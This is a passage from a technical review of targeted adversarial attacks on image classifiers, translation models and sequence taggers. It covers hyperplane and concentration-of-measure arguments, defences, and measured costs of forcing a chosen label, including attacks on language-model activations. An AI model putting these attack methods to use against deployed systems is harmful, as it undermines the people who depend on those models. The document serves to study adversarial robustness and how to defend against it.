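Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how common this is for an English-to-Chinese transformer on 1,418 news sentences. They checked the edited source with a bilingual dictionary and counted a success as invalid if the attack had added a source word that means the new target word, or had deleted the source word that the missing target word translates. The last column below is their success rate multiplied by the share of successes that passed this check.

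| Attack | Goal | Success rate | Invalid successes | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTextFooler | A chosen word appears | 0.85% | 25% | 0.6% |
| Seq2Sick | A chosen word appears | 59.2% | 44% | 33% |
| WTextFooler | An existing word disappears | 84.6% | 61% | 33% |
| Targeted Flips | An existing word disappears | 45.6% | 68% | 15% |
| Random replacement | An existing word disappears | 53.9% | 64% | 19% |

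Much of the apparent targeted overhead came from using searches poorly suited to making a chosen word appear. WTextFooler, which substitutes similar words, made a word disappear about 100 times as often as it made a chosen one appear, and randomly replacing 30% of the source never produced the chosen word. Seq2Sick, which was designed for keywords, had the same valid success rate as the best removal attack.

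The two 33% figures probably match by coincidence, because the dictionary check can err in both directions. It can miss related words, as when Seq2Sick got "police arrest" into a summary by adding "detectives" and "apprehended". It can also reject a removal where the attack used a synonym missing from the dictionary and the old translation was still correct. Seq2Sick could also place its keyword anywhere, while the removal attacks had to target a particular word.

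Wu and colleagues then set stricter rules for removal. The attack must not change the chosen source word, the sentence should remain fluent and meaningful, and none of the word's dictionary translations may appear in the output. Under these rules, random replacement succeeded 10.6% of the time on the transformer. Seq2Sick, with its objective reversed to remove words, reached 47.2%, and a new attack called TWGA reached 72.9%. On 53,834 examples from the web, TWGA reached 57.9%.

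Translation models therefore have a real weakness to removal, even when the attacker can't change the word itself. But human judges rated only 34% of a sample of TWGA's sentences meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless, so many of the edits only partly met the fluency rule. The strict test also doesn't cover replacement. A comparable test for replacement would have to forbid adding any source word that justifies the new translation, which would rule out many of Seq2Sick's edits.

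Two papers from 2025 attack commercial and speech translation systems, but neither repeats the comparison between the difficulty of removing the correct word and that of replacing it with a chosen one. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) treats every correct translation as a label, so the number of labels is infinite. Its untargeted attacks on Baidu, Ali and Google Translate lowered BLEU by up to 64%. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that targeted attacks on the speech model Seamless worked for every output language tested. Their effectiveness depended on the output language but hardly on the speaker's language.

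### From a vocabulary to nine tags

Ebrahimi and colleagues' two objectives apply unchanged to a tagger, since it also has a loss for every possible label. Raising the loss on B-LOC makes any error on "Baghdad" more likely. Lowering the loss on B-ORG aims at replacement, and lowering the loss on O aims at suppression. Suppression therefore uses the same formula as replacement in translation. The gap between removing a word and replacing it in translation is evidence about the targeted overhead, but not about whether O is easier to reach than B-ORG.

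The effect of rank applies only partly to sequence labelling. The hundredth choice in a vocabulary of 66,000 words is still among the top 0.2%, but a tagger with nine tags has only nine choices. Ebrahimi and colleagues expect targeted attacks to be relatively simple with few classes, because the attacker only has to push the input across a decision boundary. This is exactly right only with two classes. With nine, targeting still adds some difficulty, but the collapse at rank 100 in translation is a poor guide to how much.

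The success rates for keyword attacks on translation probably overstate how well similar attacks would work on a tagger. A keyword attack succeeds if the keyword appears anywhere in the translation, but an attacker who wants "Baghdad" tagged as B-ORG gains nothing if another word gets that tag. Sadrizadeh and colleagues found that their success rate dropped sharply when they fixed the keyword's position in advance. The NER test of Boucher and colleagues was similarly lenient, since it counted an attack as successful if any token received the chosen type.

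The sharp fall in success from one keyword to three suggests that controlling many tags could be hard, but it may exaggerate the difficulty for a single name. Cheng and colleagues drew their keywords at random, so the model was not especially likely to output them together. The tags on "New" and "York" mark parts of the same name, so with a CRF, changing one can help to change the other.

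## Why every class can be close: the hyperplane argument

An attacker can often make an image classifier output almost any wrong class, such as "guacamole" for a tabby cat, by changing the image slightly. This is surprising if we picture classes as countries on a map, where each country borders only a few others. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, asked how an input can be close to every class at once. Earlier explanations, based on concentration of measure (in many dimensions, most points lie close to any large enough region), covered only untargeted attacks until Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) extended them to chosen classes in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

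Shamir and colleagues measure closeness by Hamming distance, the number of coordinates in which two inputs differ. Turning one black pixel white gives a Hamming distance of 1, and so does turning it dark grey. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by an invisible amount gives a distance of 784.

### Moving from one cell to another

Suppose m hyperplanes (flat boundaries) divide the n-dimensional input space into cells. Every input lies on the positive or negative side of each hyperplane, so each cell has its own pattern of m signs. Twenty hyperplanes can form 2²⁰ cells, or about a million. The classifier labels each cell, and many cells may share a label.

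The coefficients of the m hyperplanes form a matrix M, with a row for each hyperplane and a column for each input coordinate. An input x produces the m values Mx + b, where b is a list of constants. The signs of these values identify the cell that contains x. Raising one coordinate of x by 1 adds that coordinate's column of M to these values.

Shamir and colleagues prove that if some combination of at most k columns has the target cell's sign pattern, an attacker can reach that cell from any input by changing at most k coordinates. The proof has four steps:

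1. Let d be the change to the input that produces this combination. It alters at most k coordinates, and Md has the target's signs.
2. Multiply the change by a positive number c. The new input x + cd has the values (Mx + b) + cMd.
3. As c grows, Mx + b stays the same while cMd gets larger. Once c is large enough, every value has the same sign as the matching entry of Md.
4. The new input therefore lies in the target cell, and it still differs from x in at most k coordinates.

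For example, suppose an input has the values 3, −1 and 2 on three hyperplanes. The attacker wants the signs −, + and +, and can change two coordinates, whose columns are (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). Changing either coordinate alone is not enough. Raising the first, for instance, makes the third value negative before the first value. Raising both by c gives 3 − 2c, −1 + c and 2 + 2c. At c = 2, the values are −1, 1 and 6, which have the right signs.

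The change d depends only on the target cell, so changing the same few coordinates reaches that cell from every starting point, although some starting points need a larger c.

Some partitions force the attacker to change every coordinate, for example when all the coordinates are below 1 in one cell and above 2 in another. But separating such cells takes 2n hyperplanes, and Shamir and colleagues were interested in typical partitions with far fewer.

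### Two changes among 250 coordinates

To estimate how often a few columns combine into the right pattern, Shamir and colleagues assume that the signs in M are random, with plus and minus equally likely. A single column then has a given pattern of 20 signs with a probability of about one in a million, so an attacker who changes one coordinate needs about a million coordinates to choose from.

Two columns g and h give many more patterns, because the attacker can mix them in any proportion. As the direction of the change turns through a full circle in the plane of the two coordinates, each of the m values is zero at exactly two opposite points. If no two values are zero at the same point, these 2m points divide the circle into 2m arcs, each with its own sign pattern. With 20 hyperplanes, each such pair of columns gives 40 patterns.

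An input with 250 coordinates has 31,125 pairs of columns, which together give 1,245,000 patterns. This is more than the 1,048,576 possible patterns, so Shamir and colleagues conclude that changing two coordinates is typically enough to reach any chosen cell.

The heuristic step treats the patterns from different pairs as independent, but they overlap because all pairs that include g share the pattern of g and its opposite. Independent patterns would cover about 70% of all patterns at 250 coordinates, but in a test on a random matrix, the actual patterns covered only about 35%. "Typically" is therefore too strong at 250, although the coverage rises quickly with more coordinates. The argument also relies heavily on the assumption of random signs, and training doesn't choose a model's coefficients at random.

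With three changes, the same count gives 382 patterns for every three columns, and 27 coordinates would be enough to match the number of cells. An untargeted attacker needs only one change, because moving any coordinate far enough in one direction or the other always reaches a different cell, though not always one with a different label. The targeted overhead, measured in coordinates, is therefore very small.

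### From hyperplanes to neural networks

Shamir and colleagues then turn to networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning its scores change at constant rates until some unit switches on or off. The network computes m scores, one for each class, from n input coordinates.

The attacker starts from an input x and picks any input y that the network assigns to the target class. The aim is to give x exactly the same m scores as y while changing only m of its coordinates:

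1. Move in a straight line from x to y and record the scores along the way. They form a path made of straight pieces.
2. Return to x, choose m coordinates, and keep all the others fixed. Near x, an m × m matrix describes how these coordinates affect the scores.
3. Invert the matrix to find the change that moves the scores along the path.
4. Continue until the path bends or a unit switches, compute the new matrix, and repeat until the scores equal those of y.

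Matching m scores by adjusting m coordinates gives m equations in m unknowns. The attacker may have to adjust the same coordinates thousands of times, which doesn't increase the Hamming distance but could greatly increase the Euclidean distance. The argument therefore works only for Hamming distance.

The search can get stuck at a point where a unit switches, if the step computed from the old matrix leads across that point and the step computed from the new one leads back. Letting the attacker change one more coordinate solves this, because many different changes then produce the same scores and the attacker can pick one that leads across. The steps can also become shorter and shorter, so the search never gets past a certain point. The extra coordinate helped with this in experiments, but Shamir and colleagues couldn't prove that it always does.

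The search also fails if the matrix can't be inverted. If fewer than m units in some layer of a ReLU network are active, no choice of coordinates gives an invertible matrix. Shamir and colleagues dismiss the possibility of a singular matrix because a random matrix is almost never singular, but the matrices of a ReLU network aren't random. So although the result for hyperplanes is a theorem, the claim that about m coordinates are enough for a network is a plausible estimate.

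### Eleven pixels for a handwritten 7

Shamir and colleagues tested the estimate on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in ten classes. They trained a small network with 256 hidden units to an accuracy of 95.7% and chose the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images. By changing only these pixels, they made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits.

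The attack controlled all ten scores. When the target was a 3, they matched those of the chosen example to two decimal places. The score for 3 rose from 2.37 to 18.69, and the score for 7 fell from 11.98 to 4.52. Many of the runs failed, and with 10 pixels the search found nothing.

This demonstration comes from one small network, and the published examples all start from a 7. The failure with 10 pixels doesn't mean an attacker needs 11, because the search had to reproduce every score exactly, and an attacker who only wants the network to output 3 doesn't need a particular score for 8. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) cites a median of 9 changed pixels for one attack on an unprotected MNIST network and a mean of 8.5 for another. These figures aren't for a target digit fixed in advance, so they don't test the estimate directly.

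### What the number of changes leaves out

In the "New York" example, an attacker who can set each score separately can suppress the name by raising the O score on both words, or replace it by raising the organisation score on both. Hamming distance doesn't distinguish these attacks, because each changes two labels.

| Goal | Fewest scores changed | Smallest Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 1 | 0.57 |
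| Suppression | 2 | 1.52 |
| Replacement | 2 | 2.27 |

Measured by Hamming distance, suppression and replacement are equally hard. The method for networks has the same limitation, since it needs to change about m coordinates whichever class the attacker chooses. It can explain why every class is close, but not why some classes are harder to reach than others.

Shamir and colleagues also let every coordinate take any real value, whereas the brightness of a pixel normally runs from 0 to 255. In the example with three hyperplanes, c had to be more than 1.5. If the first value had been 300 instead of 3, c would have needed to be more than 150, but the Hamming distance would still have been 2. If each coordinate is limited, the attacker may not be able to make c large enough.

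*FocusBranch* (2026) is about proving that a network withstands changes to a few pixels. It also limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, except that every pixel must stay within its normal range. Shamir and colleagues suggest that an attacker could stay within such a range by making smaller changes to more coordinates, but they leave the size of this trade-off as an open problem.

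### Classifiers that resist a few large changes

Shamir and colleagues conjectured that any piecewise linear classifier has targeted adversarial examples at a small Hamming distance. They also expected that adversarial training would not affect whether such examples exist. Later research on defences gives reasons to doubt that either claim holds in general.

Truncation, a simple defence described in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022), changes how a linear classifier adds up its products of inputs and weights. The classifier discards the k largest and k smallest products and sums the rest, so an attacker gains little by making k inputs enormous. *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) proves that, for a two-class problem under its assumptions about the data, such a classifier can withstand changes to as many as √d of its d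 inputs with almost no extra errors once d is large. For an input the size of an MNIST image, √d is 28, but there is no guarantee for any particular size.

With two classes, Shamir and colleagues' estimate would be two or three coordinates. Truncation is piecewise linear, so this classifier is a counterexample to the general conjecture. Their search fails here because the changed inputs stop affecting the classifier's output once they are extreme, and the matrix can't be inverted. Ordinary networks don't truncate, so the estimate may still be right for them.

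Another defence is to have several models vote on the output. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023), each model receives a separate part of the input, so a changed pixel can affect only one vote, however extreme its value. On a ten-class image benchmark, one version guaranteed that changing any 13 pixels would leave the output the same for at least half of the test images. But its accuracy was only 62%, and a version with 92% accuracy gave the same guarantee for only 2 pixels.

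Adversarial training also helps against attacks on a few pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports a network that classified 63.8% of unedited images correctly, and 55.3% when attackers could change 10 pixels. By Shamir and colleagues' estimate, a targeted attack on this 100-class task could need about 100 pixels, so the result doesn't contradict them. It shows that a defence can be useful even if adversarial examples still exist further away.

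### Explanations that measure the size of the change

Later work has tried to explain why small Euclidean changes are enough. In a linear model with random weights and d inputs, the distance to the decision boundary is typically about 1/√d of the input's Euclidean norm, or 3.6% for 784 inputs. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri prove a similar result for deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. The result holds because these networks behave almost like linear models near a given input. The proof covers untrained networks with random weights and a single output. The attacker wants to flip the sign of that output, so there is no choice of target.

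Adi Shamir returned to the question with different co-authors in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021). They start from the observation that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. They propose that training has two phases. In the first, the decision boundary moves very close to this surface. In the second, it develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

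In this account, a photo of a cat is close to "guacamole" because the boundary runs just above or below the surface. The attacker moves the photo slightly off the surface, into a region where the network outputs "guacamole" for images that don't look like guacamole. When Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel forced attacks to stay on the surface, the changes had to be much larger and began to resemble the target, for instance by giving a plane the shape of a bird.

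They also measured the average distance from test images to the boundary while a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. The distance fell quickly at first and then fluctuated, which fits the two phases. But the model mainly covers two classes, and for more classes they only remark that the boundaries should have roughly perpendicular directions. If so, an image could reach each class by a different short step off the surface, which is what a targeted attacker needs.

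They argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples and so moves the boundary further from the images. This is compatible with the 2019 claim that adversarial examples continue to exist, because the argument is about how far away those examples are.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the region of images that a network assigns to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with more than 90% confidence. In an ordinary network, each region extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photos of the class extend in about 10 by the same measure. A region that extends in nearly every direction is close to almost any image. In a simplified model of such a region, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region goes from a few dimensions to all of them.

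Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, and those regions were further from random images. In the most robust, the regions had about 250 dimensions. How close the classes are therefore depends on the network, even when the numbers of inputs and classes stay the same.

The two measurements aren't fully independent, though. Salvatore and colleagues found points in each region by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. If the region is close to the noise, these points will still be spread over nearly all dimensions because the noise was.

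### Prescribing a whole sequence of tags

None of these researchers tested taggers, so applying their results to tagging is an inference. A sentence of L tokens with K possible tags has L × K scores. By the argument for networks, an attacker who wants to set all of them needs about L × K freely adjustable input coordinates. With nine tags, that is 18 for the two tokens of "New York" and 90 for a ten-token sentence.

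BERT-base represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, so an attacker who could set these freely would control 1,536 numbers for two tokens and 7,680 for ten. The number of tag scores grows with sentence length at the same rate. Judging by these counts alone, forcing a chosen tag on every token in a sentence is as feasible as forcing one on a single token.

The attack must also leave the other tags unchanged. In the seven-token sentence about Ekeus, setting the scores for "Baghdad" takes about 9 coordinates, but setting every score to keep the other six tags the same takes about 63.

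These numbers overstate what the attacker needs, because the right tag only has to score highest on each word, and the attacker doesn't have to fix every score. In a linear tagger, changing one coordinate can be enough to produce one tag. If B-ORG has a larger weight on some coordinate than every other tag, raising that coordinate far enough gives B-ORG the highest score. This is the hyperplane theorem with k = 1, applied to the eight differences between B-ORG and the other tags.

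*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured this kind of control in language models. Fort altered the vectors of the first few tokens of a text, with no limit on the size of the change, to make the model continue with a randomly chosen sequence of tokens. The length of the sequence he could force grew in proportion to the number of coordinates he controlled. In the Pythia models, forcing each output token took about 15 to 25 coordinates. One of nine tags carries about a fifth as much information as one of 50,000 tokens, so by this measure forcing a tag might take 3 to 5.

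An attacker who edits text has far less control, because replacing a word changes all 768 numbers in its vector at once. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort had to replace about 8 input tokens to force one output token, even though he could use any token in the vocabulary as a replacement. When he altered the vectors directly, changing about a twenty-fourth of one token's coordinates was enough.

Limits on editing reduce the options further. Suppose an attacker may replace up to two words in a ten-word sentence, and each word has ten acceptable synonyms. This allows 4,601 different texts, including the original. With nine possible tags per word, there are about 3.5 billion possible tag sequences, and these texts can produce at most 4,601 of them. If the attacker wants a particular tag on a single word, one of the texts may well produce it. But if the attacker prescribes the whole sequence,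 almost every choice is out of reach, however close the classes are in the space of vectors.

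## How much more a chosen class costs: theory and measurements from 2026

Targeted attacks give an attacker more control than untargeted ones, but they succeed less often when both may change an image by the same amount. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" because an attacker who can produce any chosen label can also produce some wrong label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call targeted attacks "much weaker", referring to their lower success rate when all attacks have the same limit on changes to the image.

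Kurakin and colleagues ran a contest for image classifiers in 2017, with 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 to 16 of its 255 brightness levels, depending on the image, and their designers could not query the defences. The best untargeted attack fooled the defences 78% of the time, and the best targeted attack produced the chosen label 40% of the time. Every targeted attack failed on all images against at least one defence.

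The same team won both contests, but the difference between its two scores reflects more than the added difficulty of forcing a chosen class. Its untargeted attack fooled eight known networks at once, in the hope that the same image would also fool an unknown one. The team found that targeted examples didn't transfer between networks this way, so it aimed its targeted attack at a few networks that defenders commonly used. The 40% therefore partly reflects how many defences resembled those networks.

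Lindqvist (2021) tested this in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* and agreed with Kurakin and colleagues. A small network classified 84.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack, 84.0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack with random targets, and 8.5% under the untargeted version. But a successful targeted attack also lowers accuracy, so the 84.0% means the targeted attack almost never worked, although Carlini and Wagner had reported a 100% success rate for it on the same dataset. With another setting, the targeted attack raised accuracy to 85.7%, which suggests a fault in how it was run.

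### Distances to the easiest and hardest class

Success rates under a fixed limit don't show how much further a targeted attacker has to go. Carlini and Wagner measured this directly by searching for the smallest change that produced each target. These are the average Euclidean lengths of the changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Images | Classes | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
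|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

On MNIST, a random target needed a change 1.3 times as long as the easiest target did. The ratio was 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 ratio is too high because the network already misclassified about 20% of the images, and the easiest attack on those had a length of zero. Without those images, the ratio would be about 1.6.

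How much more an attack must change the input to reach a chosen class also depends on how we measure the change. On ImageNet, the largest change to any one pixel was only 1.5 times as large for a random target as for the easiest one (0.006 versus 0.004). But when the attack changed as few pixels as possible, it needed to change 48 for the easiest target, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest.

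The ratio of Euclidean lengths rises from MNIST to ImageNet. Targeting might get relatively harder because the images are larger, or because ImageNet has 100 times as many classes and very different pictures. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of image size and also proved a theorem about it.

### Why most points are close to a large region

Their theorem relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many dimensions, most points lie close to any large region. The effect is small on an ordinary globe, where extending the northern hemisphere south by a tenth of the globe's radius increases its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, a hemisphere extended by the same fraction of the radius covers at least 99.6% of the surface, according to a bound in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues,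 2018).

Images with n pixel values between 0 and 1 are points in an n-dimensional cube. One half of the cube, for example, contains the images whose average pixel value is below 0.5. The average of many random pixels is nearly always close to 0.5, so a tiny change to each pixel is usually enough to move a random point into this half. When n is large, 90% of all points are within a Euclidean distance of 0.37 from it, whatever the exact value of n. By comparison, two random colour images of 64 × 64 pixels are about 45 apart.

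Any other region that fills at least half of the cube is also close to most points. If we add all points within a distance ε of such a region, the enlarged region leaves out at most a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube. For ε = 1, this is about 4%.

Shafahi and colleagues used this fact to prove that untargeted adversarial examples exist for any classifier, under certain assumptions about the images. If a class fills at most half of the cube, the other classes together fill at least half, so most points in the class are close to another class. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives an argument of the same form, showing that most points have a neighbour in a different region but not which region that is. A targeted attacker needs to reach one particular region, which may fill only a tenth or a thousandth of the cube.

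### The extra radius for a small target

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues solve this by enlarging the target region until it fills half of the cube. Let the region fill at least a share V₀, and add all points within a distance r of it. Suppose the enlarged region still fills less than half. The rest of the cube then fills more than half, so at most a share e^(−πr²) of the cube is further than r from that rest. But the original target region is further than r from it, so the target region can't be larger than e^(−πr²). If r is large enough to make e^(−πr²) smaller than V₀, this is a contradiction. The enlarged region must therefore fill at least half of the cube once r exceeds

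r = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

From there, the untargeted argument applies unchanged, and a further distance of ε reaches all but a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube. A targeted attack therefore needs a radius of at most ε + r, compared with at most ε for an untargeted attack.

The extra radius grows very slowly as the target region gets smaller. It is 0.86 for a region that fills a tenth of the cube, 1.48 for a thousandth and 2.10 for a millionth. Shafahi and colleagues had already proved an inequality for regions of any size, which gives smaller values of 0.51 for a tenth and 1.23 for a thousandth.

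This argument limits the Euclidean length of the change, whereas the hyperplane argument concerns only the number of coordinates that change. This argument also holds for every target class and every classifier with no class region smaller than V₀.

The formula for r doesn't include the number of pixels. If an untargeted attacker may make a change of length ε, a targeted attacker needs at most (1 + r/ε)² times the squared error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure changes by their mean squared error, which is the squared length divided by n, and keep it fixed as n grows. This means ε grows in proportion to √n, so the factor approaches 1.

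Suppose there are ten classes of equal size and the untargeted error is 0.0001, which corresponds to changing each pixel value by about 1% of its range. The ratio is then 3.1 for colour images of 64 × 64 pixels (ε = 1.11) and 1.3 for those of 400 × 400 pixels (ε = 6.93).

This result is weaker than it may seem, because an attacker may not need such a large ε. In the example with average pixel values, 90% of points are within 0.37 of the half with the lowest averages and within 0.74 of the tenth with the lowest averages. Reaching the smaller region takes twice the length and four times the squared error, however many pixels we add. Under the theorem, the extra length becomes negligible relative to the untargeted length only if the untargeted length keeps growing. The extra length does become negligible compared with the size of the whole cube, but so does the untargeted length.

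### The same pictures at four sizes

To test the effect of size, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photos of 15 kinds of vegetable seeds.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photos of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

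For each dataset and size, they trained 16 models, combining four network designs with four types of training or defence. They attacked each model without a target, following the gradient until the label changed, and recorded the squared error at which 90% of the attacks had succeeded. They then attacked the most robust model for each dataset and size again, with every class as a target.

The table shows the targeted squared error divided by the untargeted squared error. The last two columns show the square root of this ratio at the smallest and largest sizes, which is the ratio of Euclidean lengths.

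| Dataset and target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Length, 64 | Length, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 1.95 | 1.50 |
| VegSeed, hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 | 2.50 | 1.77 |
| Food-30, average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 | 1.89 | 1.62 |
| Food-30, hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 | 2.34 | 2.10 |
| ResynthDB, average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 | 1.86 | 1.97 |
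| ResynthDB, hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 | 2.54 | 2.55 |

On average, a targeted attack needed a change 1.5 to 2 times as long as an untargeted one, and even the hardest class needed less than 2.6 times. For the VegSeed images at 400 pixels, the typical change per pixel value was about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255 without a target and 2.5 with one. An attacker who could hide the untargeted change could probably hide the targeted one too. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested every pair of original and target classes and found none for which the attack was practically impossible.

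The evidence that the overhead shrinks with size is weaker. The ratio fell clearly on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it fell and then rose above its starting value. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to numerical fluctuations, because the changes at that size were extremely small.

Another possible reason is that the most robust model changed between image sizes. On ResynthDB, it was an adversarially trained network at the three smaller sizes, but at 400 pixels it was a network that used image compression as its defence and also shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels before classifying it. The most robust VegSeed model also had a different design at 64 pixels than at the other sizes. Only the most robust Food-30 model had the same design and training method at every size, so the fall from 3.56 to 2.63 on Food-30 is the best evidence for an effect of size.

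Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also adjusted the step size to find the smallest successful change only for the untargeted attacks. For the targeted attacks, they fixed it at 0.01. A badly chosen step size can make an attack miss the smallest change, so the true overhead is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows. How this affected the trend is unclear.

### Smaller errors but longer changes

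Both kinds of attack needed a smaller error per pixel value on larger images. Without a target, the error fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 22 on ResynthDB between 64 and 400 pixels. But the number of pixel values rose by a factor of 39, so the total length of the change increased:

| Dataset | Untargeted, 64 | Untargeted, 400 | Targeted, 64 | Targeted, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
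| VegSeed | 2.9 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Food-30 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| ResynthDB | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

These lengths follow from the reported errors for the average target. The difference between the targeted and untargeted lengths fell from 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed but rose from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30 and from 0.8 to 1.2 on ResynthDB. The theorem's extra radius would be about 0.9 to 1.0 at every size if the classes were equally large.

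The error per pixel value is still the better measure of whether a person would notice the change. If we enlarge an altered picture without adding detail, the change looks the same and its error stays the same, but its Euclidean length increases. So we can fairly conclude that the attacks became less visible on larger images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues present the decrease in the absolute gap between the two squared errors as agreeing with their theorem, but it doesn't mean that the extra distance to a chosen class decreased.

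The measured lengths also show that real images are unlike random points in the cube. If images filled the cube evenly and the classes divided it equally, an untargeted change of about 0.4 would be enough to misclassify 90% of images, according to the inequality of Shafahi and colleagues. The measured lengths are 2 to 15 times as large. The attacks may not have found the smallest changes, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of this size on Food-30.

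### Why the theorem doesn't apply to real photographs

Concentration of measure describes points spread over the whole cube. If all the pictures of one class are in a tiny part of it, far from any boundary, they can be hard to attack even when most of the cube is close to a boundary. The theorems account for this with U, the highest density of a class compared with an even spread. The share of the class that an attack can't reach is at most U·e^(−πε²), which is a useful limit only if U isn't too large.

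Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is almost entirely inside a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This condition isn't sufficient, because several classes might share the same small volume. A robust classifier exists if each class has its own small region and these regions are far enough apart, but the proof doesn't give a general way to find it.

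Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether their image classes are concentrated in this way. They fitted the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). For the average VegSeed class, λ was 0.80 for images 32 pixels a side and 2.91 for images 96 pixels a side. λ also rose with image size in the other two datasets, so the volumes shrink at least exponentially.

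With densities this high, U is at least e^(λn), and the limit is useful only when the squared error is above roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.80, that threshold is about 0.25, the squared error from turning every pixel of a pure black-and-white picture mid-grey. The largest untargeted error in the comparison with targeted attacks was 0.00067, so the theorem gives no useful limit for attacks as small as those that worked. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge this for the untargeted version.

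The box volumes are rough estimates. A box in 27,648 dimensions needs more than 27,648 images to have any volume, but VegSeed has only 300 per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 100 variants of each image by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing it. Variants of 300 images probably cover less of the space than 30,000 different images would, so the true volumes may be larger. But they would have to be enormously larger for the theorem to be useful here.

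The small volumes also weaken the assumption about V₀. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial share of the cube. But if the pictures of a class occupy an exponentially small volume, a classifier can be accurate even if its region for that class is exponentially small. If V₀ were e^(−λn), the extra squared error per pixel value would be λ/π in every dimension, instead of vanishing. Trained networks don't need to have regions that small, and the moderate perturbations in the measured attacks suggest that they don't, but this is an assumption of the theorem.

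Shafahi and colleagues had concluded that the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions, is the main cause of adversarial examples. In one test, they enlarged MNIST digits by repeating each pixel, which adds dimensions but no detail. The larger photographs in the 2026 experiments contain detail that the smaller versions lack, so either the extra dimensions or the extra detail could have made the attacks easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

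### The volume of a tag sequence

For taggers, the volume argument is again only an inference. Suppose a tagger reads L tokens, and that their vectors together form a point in a cube. If the K possible tags take up equal shares for each token, independently of the other tokens, every complete tag sequence fills a share K^(−L) of the cube. Putting this in place of V₀ gives

r = √(L·ln K/π)

For nine tags, the extra radius is:

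| Prescribed tokens | Possible outputs | Extra radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 81 | 1.18 |
| 7 | 4,782,969 | 2.21 |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 2.64 |

Prescribing ten tags instead of one multiplies the number of possible outputs by almost 400 million, but it multiplies the extra radius by only √10 ≈ 3.2. This is because the squared lengths add, as they did for "New York" when the two words' scores could change independently.

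Longer sentences also give the attacker more coordinates. With 768 numbers per token, a sentence of L tokens has 768·L coordinates. If the attacker prescribes every tag, the squared extra radius is L·ln 9/π, so the extra squared error per coordinate is about 0.0009 at any sentence length. If the attacker chooses only one tag, the target region fills a ninth of the cube at any length, so the extra squared error per coordinate falls from 0.0009 for one token to 0.00009 for ten and approaches zero as the sentence grows, as in the theorem.

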